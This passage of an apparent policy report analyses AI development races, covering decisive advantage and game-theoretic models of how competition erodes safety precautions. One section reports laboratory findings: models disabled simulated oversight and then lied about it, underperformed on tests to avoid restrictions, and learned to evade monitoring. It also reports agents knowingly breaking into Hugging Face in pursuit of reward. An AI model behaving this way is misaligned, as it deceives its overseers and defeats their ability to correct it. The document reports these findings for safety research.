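Some argue that slow progress in AI would not produce a decisive advantage, for two reasons. A rival that saw itself losing would have time to steal the research or attack the project. Gradual advances would also spread across borders, so a country could remain competitive without being at the frontier. AI that automates AI research might make progress fast enough to avoid both problems, but methods for controlling one generation of AI might then fail on a later one that was orders of magnitude more capable.

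Leopold Aschenbrenner's answer is to build a long lead and use part of it to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a builder could keep such a lead for long enough. If China saw that it was losing, it might attack the American project before it was finished. China would be more likely to hold back if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety. The United States could avoid both problems by keeping its progress secret, but Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely for a project that needs so much energy, equipment and staff.

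The whole argument depends on the assumption of decisive advantage, which some experts reject. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. If he is right, there is much less support for the claim that an escaped system could overpower any state. But the builder would also lose its strongest reason to hurry, because a rival's superintelligence would not leave it defenceless.

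### Defences that fall short of decisive advantage

A builder may reply that it does not want to dominate anyone, and that to stop an attack it might need only a system that repairs software, detects intruders or shoots down drones. Katzke and Futerman allow for this reply by distinguishing a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological advantage. Rendall and colleagues mention proposals to develop AI that favours defenders, but say that more research is needed to find out whether and how this can be done.

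Such a system would not necessarily be able to destroy its owner. The damage it could do depends largely on where the owner deploys it. Bengio and colleagues point to the infrastructure it interacts with, the resources it can reach and the actions it is allowed to take. A builder can limit all of these, but the limits may also reduce protection. A tool that repairs a power grid's software, for example, needs permission to change it. If a country installed the same tool in every grid, hospital and ministry, one fault or unintended goal could affect them all at once, much as Scharre fears for weapons that share a design. The previous section's example of a patching tool, in which losing control was a tenth as bad as subjection, is therefore realistic only if the owner has restricted what the tool can reach.

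The argument about speed is weaker too. A builder that does not need to outrun every rival can stop to test its system. But it cannot choose its pace freely, because a defence that works against this year's attacks may fail against next year's. If the rival's AI improves rapidly, the defence must too, and the builder again has little time to develop ways to control it. The builder can largely avoid this problem if the rival's AI improves slowly.

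The argument about competitive pressure holds up best, because builders of modest systems also have to divide money and staff between capability and control. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies under pressure may cut back on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop, such as limits on a system's access and permissions. Those limits are the main reason to expect that the failure of a modest defence would be survivable.

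### Evidence that models act outside their authority

Builders of defensive systems will probably start from the same general-purpose models that AI companies are developing now, so those models' behaviour is relevant evidence. Bengio and colleagues reviewed the laboratory findings in February 2026. In some experiments, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Models also regularly recognised that they were being tested, which makes their good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Countermeasures reduced such behaviour but did not eliminate it.

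Many of these experiments put models in situations designed to provoke misconduct, and the models usually made basic mistakes or failed to hide what they had done. Bengio and colleagues were also reassured that the models could not work alone for long, but the length of task that agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer, outside a laboratory test of this kind. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, the signal that training teaches them to maximise. If that reading is correct, the case differs from the Patriot shootings because better information would have saved the Tornado, whereas the agents already knew they were breaking the rules. The incident would then count as misalignment, though not as a full loss of control.

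A builder's chance of catching such behaviour early depends on oversight, which includes auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. *Loss of Oversight* draws on interviews with 25 experts to assess how this oversight is likely to change. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues wrote the report for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

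The institute argues in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that as systems take on longer tasks with less human involvement, how far people can trust them will depend on the quality of oversight. Bengio and colleagues describe how oversight can fail when developers penalise a model for evading their tests, because the model may learn to evade monitoring instead of doing what they intended. If oversight weakens, a builder unsure of its system's goals will be less able to rely on monitoring to make up for that uncertainty.

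In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) found that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. The sources may be more worried than their colleagues, and their fears do not measure how dangerous the models are, but they know about models that outsiders have not been able to examine.

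According to Mills, staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would keep the models away from outside attackers, but Anthropic says that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company that lets an unreleased model write its code and do its research may give the model access to the systems the company needs to control it.

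## The race-to-the-precipice model: enmity, closeness and information

A builder has good reason to fear a disaster with its own system, so the claim that hurried building lowers safety needs an explanation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) offers one in a short mathematical model. In the model, teams that all fear a disaster still cut their precautions, because each would rather win the race than let another team win. How far they cut depends on how much they dislike losing to each other, how many teams there are, how close they are in the race and what they know about one another's strength.

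### How the race works

Suppose n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which reflects its talent, money and equipment. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins and the others stop. The winner's system then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

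A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is the team's enmity. At enmity 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of enmity 0.4, where another firm's victory is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

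Enmity is closely related to the earlier comparison of expected losses. It is the loss from the rival's success, Lr, divided by the loss from a disaster, Lc. A builder that considers losing control ten times as bad as subjection has an enmity of 0.1. The state that Katzke and Futerman describe, which cares only about its own survival, has an enmity of 1.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 5, a strong team can take every precaution and still beat a weak team that takes none. If µ is 0.2, even the strongest possible team would lose if it took every precaution and its rival took none. At µ = 1, the largest possible advantage in capability exactly offsets the point lost to complete safety.

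### The equilibrium when nobody knows anyone's strength

In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. All the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning.

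To find that level, consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- **The gain.** Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and an equally safe rival's victory is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es. The expected gain is therefore ε·es/µ.
- **The cost.** The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

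At equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so es/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). The teams stop cutting safety before it reaches zero because a win that will probably end in disaster is worth little to them.

With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity 1, safety (s) is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team has a half chance of winning and the winning system has a half chance of being safe, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both teams took full precautions, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would rise to 0.5. Neither will do so alone, because the other could then win by being slightly less careful. At enmity 0.5, the formula gives s = 1, so the chance of disaster is zero.

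### What teams do when they know more

If each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams take more care over safety. A strong team will probably win anyway, so cutting corners mostly makes its victory more dangerous. A weak team seldom wins, so it has little to lose by being reckless in the few cases where it does.

Suppose each of two teams sets its safety at a fixed fraction k of its capability x. Each extra unit of capability adds 1 − k to a rival's score, so a team that cuts safety by ε overtakes rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) higher than its own. The expected gain is ε·ekx/((1 − k)µ), and the expected cost is ε·x/µ. Setting them equal gives k = 1/(1 + e). With n teams, safety is s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. In a two-team race with enmity 1, a team with capability 0.9 chooses safety of 0.45, and a team with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1.

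If every team knows every capability, the outcome depends on the gap, Δ, between the top two. The second team can win only by setting its safety at least Δ below the leader's, which would give it a payoff of at most s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. A challenge is therefore not worth making as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without inviting a challenge, so it chooses

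s = Δ/e

or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

The table gives the chance of disaster at µ = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

In this model, ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Once it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close, it has a reason to take that risk. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a danger that comes from true knowledge.

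Whether teams should know each other's capabilities is less clear. At enmity 0.5, two teams are safer if they know both capabilities, because a leader with a gap of at least 0.5 can choose complete safety. A leader that knows only its own capability can't rule out a rival almost as strong, so even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only two-thirds.

Public information becomes more dangerous than private information when enmity is high and capability matters more. With two teams, enmity 1 and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when everything is public. With private information, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if every other team is weak too. With public information, the winner is dangerous if the top two teams are close in capability, which happens more often.

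These percentages illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or e for a real AI race.

### Why a close second makes the leader less safe

The formula s = Δ/e applies to a leader that knows it is ahead. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.1, the leader runs a 90 per cent risk of disaster. It would like to be more careful, but then the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake it by taking less care. A gap of 0.5 reduces the risk to 50 per cent. Halving the enmity to 0.5 would make the risk 80 per cent at a gap of 0.1 and zero at a gap of 0.5.

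The model supports part of the defensive argument, because a longer lead makes the winner safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both want the United States to have a longer lead so that it has time for safety. But the lead grows only if the builder speeds up more than its rival does. If both sides double their effort and the lead stays the same, the builder has spent more effort without gaining any safety.

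The time a leading team has for precautions depends on its lead over the second-ranked team, whoever that is. An American company may be well ahead of every Chinese laboratory but only just ahead of another American company. Its enmity towards the domestic competitor is probably lower, which helps, but a year's lead over China doesn't give it a year for precautions if the other American company could overtake it next month.

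In the model, the leader uses its whole advantage to improve safety because winning by a wide margin is no better than winning narrowly. This assumption fits Aschenbrenner's view that the contest has a decisive end. It fits less well with Anthropic's view of a continuing contest, in which a lead is valuable in itself and the leader may prefer to keep it.

Later work finds that the effect of closeness depends partly on how hostile the rivals are. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, so closeness is dangerous, as in the 2013 model. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) summarises this line of work as finding that a larger gap makes the race riskier when enmity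 is high. A long lead is less reassuring against a rival that regards defeat as intolerable, because a desperate state that is far behind may see deploying an unsafe system early as its only chance.

### When more teams add to the danger

More teams usually mean more risk. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the gain from a small cut in safety does not depend on the number of teams. The expected loss from that cut falls as teams are added, because each team is less likely to win and so has less expected benefit to lose. When every team knows every team's capability, more teams share the same range of capabilities, so the average gap between the top two of n teams shrinks to µ/(n + 1).

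Adding teams can, however, lower the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. Each team becomes more reckless as the number of rivals grows, but the winner among many teams is likely to be highly capable, and highly capable teams are careful. If capability matters enough, the second effect is larger. At µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent. With public information, the same change raises it from about 10 to 22 per cent.

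Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the usual result with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, they spend a larger share of it on speed, so artificial general intelligence arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. Giving each firm more resources always makes it arrive sooner. But when there are few competitors, the extra resources can also improve safety, because firms then have enough to spend on both, according to a summary of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026).

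A government that starts its own project for defence adds a competitor, which is a drawback under this argument. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make an exception for a public project that puts safety ahead of speed, because it could offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private firms to slow down. A government that starts a defensive project because it fears a rival is about to win would find it hard to stay that patient.

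Polborn (2025) had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about how the number of developers affects risk. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, every developer ends up with a product, and they compete on how powerful their products are. Loosening the restrictions on a product makes it more powerful, and the loosest restrictions anyone chooses determine the chance of catastrophe. A lone developer has no competitive reason to take risks, and two developers are the worst case. With more than two, a small increase in power is less likely to decide who wins, so each developer has less reason to take the risk.

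In Polborn's formula, a third competitor reduces the pressure only if the prize is worth less than the loss from a catastrophe. If the prize is worth more, three competitors are more reckless than two. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, agrees with the majority that additional laboratories make each one race harder, provided that the danger from the whole industry at a given research effort stays the same. Going from one developer to two is therefore dangerous in all the models, but their results differ more on what each further entrant adds.

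### Whether the builder should race at all

The 2013 model assumes that every team races. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, call it foundational but object that it does not account for the incentives behind the players' decisions to invest. A defensive builder has to decide whether to invest before it races. The following calculation, which is original to this report, extends the model to cover that decision.

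Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, with enmity 0.5 and µ = 0.4. If both race, each chooses a safety level of 0.4/(0.5 × 2) = 0.4, which is the probability that its system is safe if it wins. The builder wins half the time and receives 1 if its system is safe. When the rival wins, the builder receives 0.5 if the rival's system is safe. The builder's expected payoff from racing is therefore 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30.

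If the builder stays out, the rival is certain to win and has no reason to cut its precautions, so in the model it chooses complete safety. The builder then receives 1 − e, or 0.50, which is more than it can expect from competing.

The comparison changes with enmity, as the table shows for µ = 0.4.

| Enmity | Chance of disaster if both race | Value of racing | Value of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
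| 0.2 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 78% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.10 | 0 |

At very low enmity, the race is safe and the builder loses nothing by joining. At an enmity of between about 0.23 and 0.87, staying out is better. Above that, racing is better again, even though it is more dangerous than at any lower enmity. At enmity 1, staying out is worth nothing to the builder, so any chance of a safe victory justifies racing.

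A builder that exaggerates how bad the rival's success would be can therefore race when it would do better to stay out. Suppose the true figure is 0.5 but both governments believe it is 0.9. They race, with a 78 per cent chance of disaster, when either could have secured a payoff of 0.50 by staying out.

Supporters of the defensive argument can best reply that a real rival might be careless even without competition. Suppose that, left alone, the rival would build a safe system with probability r. At enmity 0.5, staying out is then worth 0.5r, which is less than the 0.30 from racing if r is below 0.6. So the builder should race if it expects the rival to run more than a 40 per cent risk of disaster without competition. The rival might run such a risk because it doesn't take the danger seriously, or because nobody knows how to make the system safe at any speed. In the second case, the builder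 would have the same difficulty with its own system.

Staying out also reduces the danger less when the remaining rivals will keep racing each other. If there are two rivals, the builder's withdrawal still leaves a two-way race, which is safer than a three-way race but still dangerous. At µ = 0.4, racing is the better choice at any enmity above 0.60, compared with 0.87 when there is only one rival. As the number of rivals grows, the threshold falls towards 0.50.

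The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues contains a similar trap. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author, told UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In the model, a firm that can convincingly commit to slower and safer development gives its competitors a reason to slow down too. A defensive builder may find such a commitment especially hard to make, because its rival would have to believe that fear will not drive the builder to speed up again.

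### What could lower enmity

Every version of the formula includes enmity, so reducing it makes a race safer regardless of what the teams know. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish two sources of enmity. States may already be enemies, or the technology may give its owner so much power that losing the race would be dangerous even if the winner were a friendly country. They think the United States would have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. They also expect little corner-cutting over a new fighter jet or tank, even between bitter rivals, because coming second would change little.

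The second source matters for a defensive project. Any state that fears subjection will have enmity closer to 1 if it believes superintelligence gives a decisive advantage. If Jeffrey Ding is right that new technologies change military power slowly, enmity should be much lower, and the same two countries would race more safely.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which firms promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Firms then mind losing less, because the winner keeps less. If enmity is 0.8, the winner gives away half the prize, and the firms regard the donations as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, their formula gives an effective enmity of 0.5. A leader with a gap of 0.2 would then raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.40.

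They find that firms gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous. But the clause works because the prize is profit, which can be divided. Two governments racing for military superiority would find it much harder to share the prize, and the loser would have to trust an all-powerful winner to keep its promise.

### What luck does to the information result

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable than that, and Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to a race between two states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state's chance of winning is

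e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where the e in this expression is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not enmity. The number m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the winner is a matter of pure chance. If m is 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65 per cent of the time, and if m is 50 it wins 99 per cent of the time. The 2013 model is the limiting case in which m is infinite.

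Luck generally makes the race safer, because a state has little reason to give up safety for a slightly better score that may not decide the outcome. When states have no information or only private information, the risk always rises as luck matters less, unless the risk is zero. With public information, the only proven result is that a race decided almost entirely by score is riskier than one decided by chance, although in simulations the risk also rises steeply as luck matters less.

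Luck also affects whether secrecy or openness is safer. Openness shows some states that they are far apart, which makes them more cautious, and others that they are close, which makes them reckless. Armstrong and colleagues found that the second effect can be larger in a highly decisive race between bitter rivals. As luck becomes more important, states in close races become cautious fastest, because small cuts in safety had affected the result most in those races. Openness then becomes safer than secrecy. In the main example, with enmity 0.9 and µ = 1.44, this happens when decisiveness falls to about 6. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private information at every level of decisiveness.

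Which case describes AI depends on how predictable progress is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race is more decisive when researchers expect rapid progress and know what they need to do. They give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States spent heavily on the project and later tested the bomb despite lingering fears that it would ignite the atmosphere.

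When it appeared, the paper suggested that excitement about language models might be making AI look more predictable than it was. Since then, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete has grown at a fairly steady rate. If companies can now count on extra computing power and staff to produce a better model, decisiveness is higher than it was, and publishing evidence that the race is nearly tied is more dangerous.

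The paper's historical cases suggest that information about a rival can either restrain a race or intensify it. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Reliable information might have prevented that build-up. By contrast, the Americans learned from the public launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 that they were behind in a close race, and they sped up a satellite programme that they had treated as a low priority.

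These cases show that information can provoke or calm a rival, but they are weak evidence about safety levels. The missile case was mainly a race to build more missiles, and Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish such races from the contests they model, in which rivals try to invent a new technology.

Information can also affect whether a state races at all, a decision that neither model includes. Albert Einstein, who had feared a German bomb, later said that he would have done nothing to help build an American one had he known that Germany would fail. The most valuable thing for a defensive builder to know may be whether its rival has a serious project, because if there is none, the builder has no reason to build. News that the rival is close, however, encourages the builder to cut corners.

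The information hazard concerns telling rivals how capable a system is, which differs from giving them the research behind it. Gan considers sharing the research, and finds that if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and the race would disappear. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also give the builder's work to the rival it fears.

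### One winner, one round and a price for every precaution

In the 2013 model, only the winner's safety affects the chance of disaster. But a losing team may still run dangerous tests during the race, and it may finish its own system later. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's precautions count too. This makes the race more dangerous, because each team gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. Under their formula, with two teams, no information, no luck and µ = 1, counting both teams' safety equally raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 per cent at enmity 1, and from zero to 25 per cent at enmity 0.5. A builder that wins the race could therefore still suffer a disaster caused by a careless loser.

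The teams also choose their level of safety once and never revise it. A real laboratory might become much more careful as its systems grew more alarming, or punish a rival's recklessness by being reckless itself. Models that unfold over time can reach different conclusions about secrecy. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg, 2026), for instance, firms that cannot monitor each other well may race until disaster strikes, which cannot happen when each immediately sees what the other does. Researchers have also begun to test whether people behave as the equilibrium predicts, using laboratory games such as the one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

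The model also assumes that every increase in safety slows a team down. Some precautions make up for the time they take, since customers and armies both want a system that follows instructions. If the first 0.3 of safety caused no delay, no team would go below 0.3. At enmity 1 and a gap of 0.1, the leader could then choose safety of 0.4 instead of 0.1, and the chance of disaster would fall from 90 to 60 per cent. Competition would remove only the precautions that slow a team down, so the remaining danger depends on how much of the work of controlling a powerful system is of that kind.

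Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice that governments might actually face. A state either races, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system fully safe. They also let the harm of a catastrophe exceed the value of a safe victory, which they present as a departure from the 2013 model, but in that model this is equivalent to lower enmity. If losing safely is worth 0, winning safely is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −C, enmity is 1/(1 + C), so any C above 1 means an enmity below 0.5.

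Under their formulas, whether two equally capable states stop racing depends on the enmity between them. With little uncertainty about who would win (they set this parameter at 0.1), each state does best by racing, whatever the other does, if enmity is above about 0.39. Between about 0.10 and 0.39, the states face a trust dilemma, in which each will pause if it expects the other to pause. Below 0.10, each pauses regardless. If the builder instead has a lead of 0.3 on the model's scale, it pauses whatever its rival does, but the rival keeps racing unless enmity is below about 0.20.

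Armstrong and colleagues consider enmity only up to 1, which excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's win. Some governments or leaders might have that preference, particularly if they expected to be killed after a defeat but thought they might survive a loss of control. Such a builder would have no reason to stay out of the race even if the rival's system were certain to be safe.

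## When a disaster would fall on every competitor

A private risk falls only on the party that took it. When a Patriot battery shot down an American jet in 2003, Iraq lost nothing, so the risk was private to the coalition. A superintelligence that escaped control would be a shared risk, because it could harm every country, no matter who had built it.

A builder that holds back avoids the risks that would fall only on itself, but it is still exposed to a shared disaster because a careless rival may cause one. Researchers who have modelled such races disagree about whether a shared danger makes both sides more careful.

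### Developers who bear their own risk

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which unsafe developers carry the risk themselves. Two developers compete over a series of rounds. Each round brings a small benefit, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips them and moves at a higher speed, v, but with probability d it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained. If monitors catch it, it also loses that round's benefit.

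Some developers always act safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy whatever their opponent did last. Developers tend to imitate whoever is doing better, so successful strategies spread through the population.

The outcome depends on how long the race lasts. In a short race the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Two safe developers split the prize. Two unsafe developers split it v times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − d. Developers as a group are therefore better off being safe when v(1 − d) is less than 1, or

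d > 1 − 1/v

Safe conduct needs a higher risk than this in order to spread. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe opponent, and count the prize, per unit of time at normal speed, as 1. A safe developer gets a half against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one, a total of 0.5. An unsafe developer gets v(1 − d) against a safe one and half of that against another unsafe one, a total of 1.5v(1 − d). The safe total is larger only when

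d > 1 − 1/(3v)

If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, the model's two thresholds are a 33 and a 78 per cent chance that a developer who cuts corners loses everything. Below 33 per cent, unsafe conduct spreads and the developers gain from it. Between the two thresholds, unsafe conduct still spreads, although the developers would all do better if they were all safe. Fear of their own disaster keeps developers safe only when the risk is above 78 per cent.

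With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94 per cent because it is more likely that at least one team will act unsafely and take the prize. In a long race, the benefits of each round matter more than the distant prize. Safe conduct then prevails unless both the risk of disaster and the chance of getting caught are low. Leopold Aschenbrenner's contest, with a decisive end a few years away, resembles the short race, while Anthropic's continuing contest is closer to the long one.

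Han and colleagues also considered shared risk, where an unsafe developer's disaster destroys some or all of its safe opponent's gains too. In a short race, this does not change the thresholds, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose in a disaster.

In a long race, sharing the risk makes unsafe conduct more common. It adds to the careful developer's losses but not to the careless one's, so carelessness becomes relatively more attractive. Suppose the benefit is 4 per round, precautions cost 1 and there is no monitoring. Under the formulas of Han and colleagues, developers who start safely and then copy their opponent have the advantage over unsafe ones when d is above 25 per cent if the risk is private. If the risk is fully shared, d must be above 50 per cent. Han and colleagues count this change as an improvement because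 unsafe development earns the developers more on average when d is between those two values, but that average leaves out everyone who is not in the race.

It also assumes that a developer can lose only what it has won in the race. A state can also lose its population and territory, even if it never builds anything.

### Why a worse disaster may not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, allows the disaster to be as costly as one likes, and finds that its cost still has no effect on when a competitor deploys. Two states race to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I. With probability a the system is safe and brings the leader a value V. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state D. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

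Leader: aV − (1 − a)D − I

Follower: −(1 − a)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following, which leaves a difference of aV − I. A state will deploy as soon as aV exceeds I, whatever the value of D.

Suppose the system costs 10, is worth 50 and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and that each state would lose 200 in a disaster. The leader's expected payoff is 40 − 40 − 10, or −10. The follower's is −40. Both expect to lose, but leading is better by 30. If each state would lose 400, the payoffs are −50 and −80, and leading is still better by 30.

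A state with no rival would wait until the system was worth at least 62.5, or 112.5 with the worse disaster, but a state that fears coming second deploys once the value passes 12.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", because the state that fears coming second deploys a system that it expects to do it more harm than good. The region grows as the disaster becomes worse, because only the upper threshold rises.

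Under nuclear deterrence, a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its opponent refrains too, while a state that strikes risks retaliation. A more destructive war therefore makes striking first less attractive relative to waiting. In Tan's race, by contrast, waiting doesn't bring this safety because the rival deploys anyway.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not by itself slow the race, because it would persuade both sides that D is larger, and the size of D doesn't affect their choice.

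A shared risk of disaster could even speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose the builder believes its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and the rival's has a 70 per cent chance. By that estimate, deploying first lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 20 if a disaster would mean a loss of 200. That exceeds the system's cost of 10, so the builder would deploy even if the system had no other value. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. It resembles the defensive builder's reply that the rival would be careless even without competition. That reply is sound if the builder is right about the two probabilities, but both sides can believe they are the more careful one, and at least one of them must be wrong.

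Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. The first puts part of the risk back on the leader alone. A regulator would require the leader to deposit money, which it would forfeit if it deployed a system without safety certification. The penalty would have to equal 2D to make the leader as cautious as the two states' joint interest requires, and Tan accepts that this is more than anyone could pay. The second remedy is to share the prize with the follower. In the example above, a follower's share of about 44 per cent would be enough.

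### When pacing pays more than racing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that shared danger can restrain competitors. In their model, two firms see each other's progress and can advance at any speed from 0 to 1, changing it at any time. The capability frontier is the more advanced firm's capability. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g, below 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, disaster arrives at a rate called the hazard, which may increase as the frontier moves further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

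Racing means developing at full speed whatever happens. When two firms are level and on the threshold, they are pacing if both advance at speed g, which keeps them safe.

Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit when both advance. If they pace, profits grow at g(α − β). With a discount rate of r, one unit of current profit is then worth

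1 / (r − g(α − β))

If they race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this danger in the effective hazard, h. It is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the hazard the firms really face. Racing is then worth

1 / (r + h − (α − β))

Pacing pays at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

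h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing together. Pacing is worthwhile when the hazard of racing is at least that large.

A firm loses more if it slows down alone, because it gives up the growth from its own capability without benefiting from a slowdown by its rival. This loss is (1 − g)α, so racing remains an equilibrium as long as h is no higher than that. The table uses values from one of the paper's examples (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5), which put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.

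| Effective hazard | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing |

When the hazard is low, neither firm will pace for long, because it can always do better by racing. When the hazard is high, the firms will not both race forever, because a firm that is ahead of a racing rival gains by slowing to the threshold for a while. The reduction in danger outweighs the part of its lead that it loses.

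The middle range is a trust dilemma, so neither firm can bring about pacing alone. In an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340 per unit of current profit, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing at once. The firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one stops pacing.

Even when the hazard is high, the firms may not pace if they start too late. When capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth and continued danger. The leader then keeps racing, even in the equilibrium that would produce pacing from a safer start.

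Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster. They point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

### Hidden progress, slow monitoring and mistrust

The threat that supports pacing depends on each firm noticing when the other speeds up. But AI companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add this gap to the model by assuming that a firm's new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys them, after a fixed lag.

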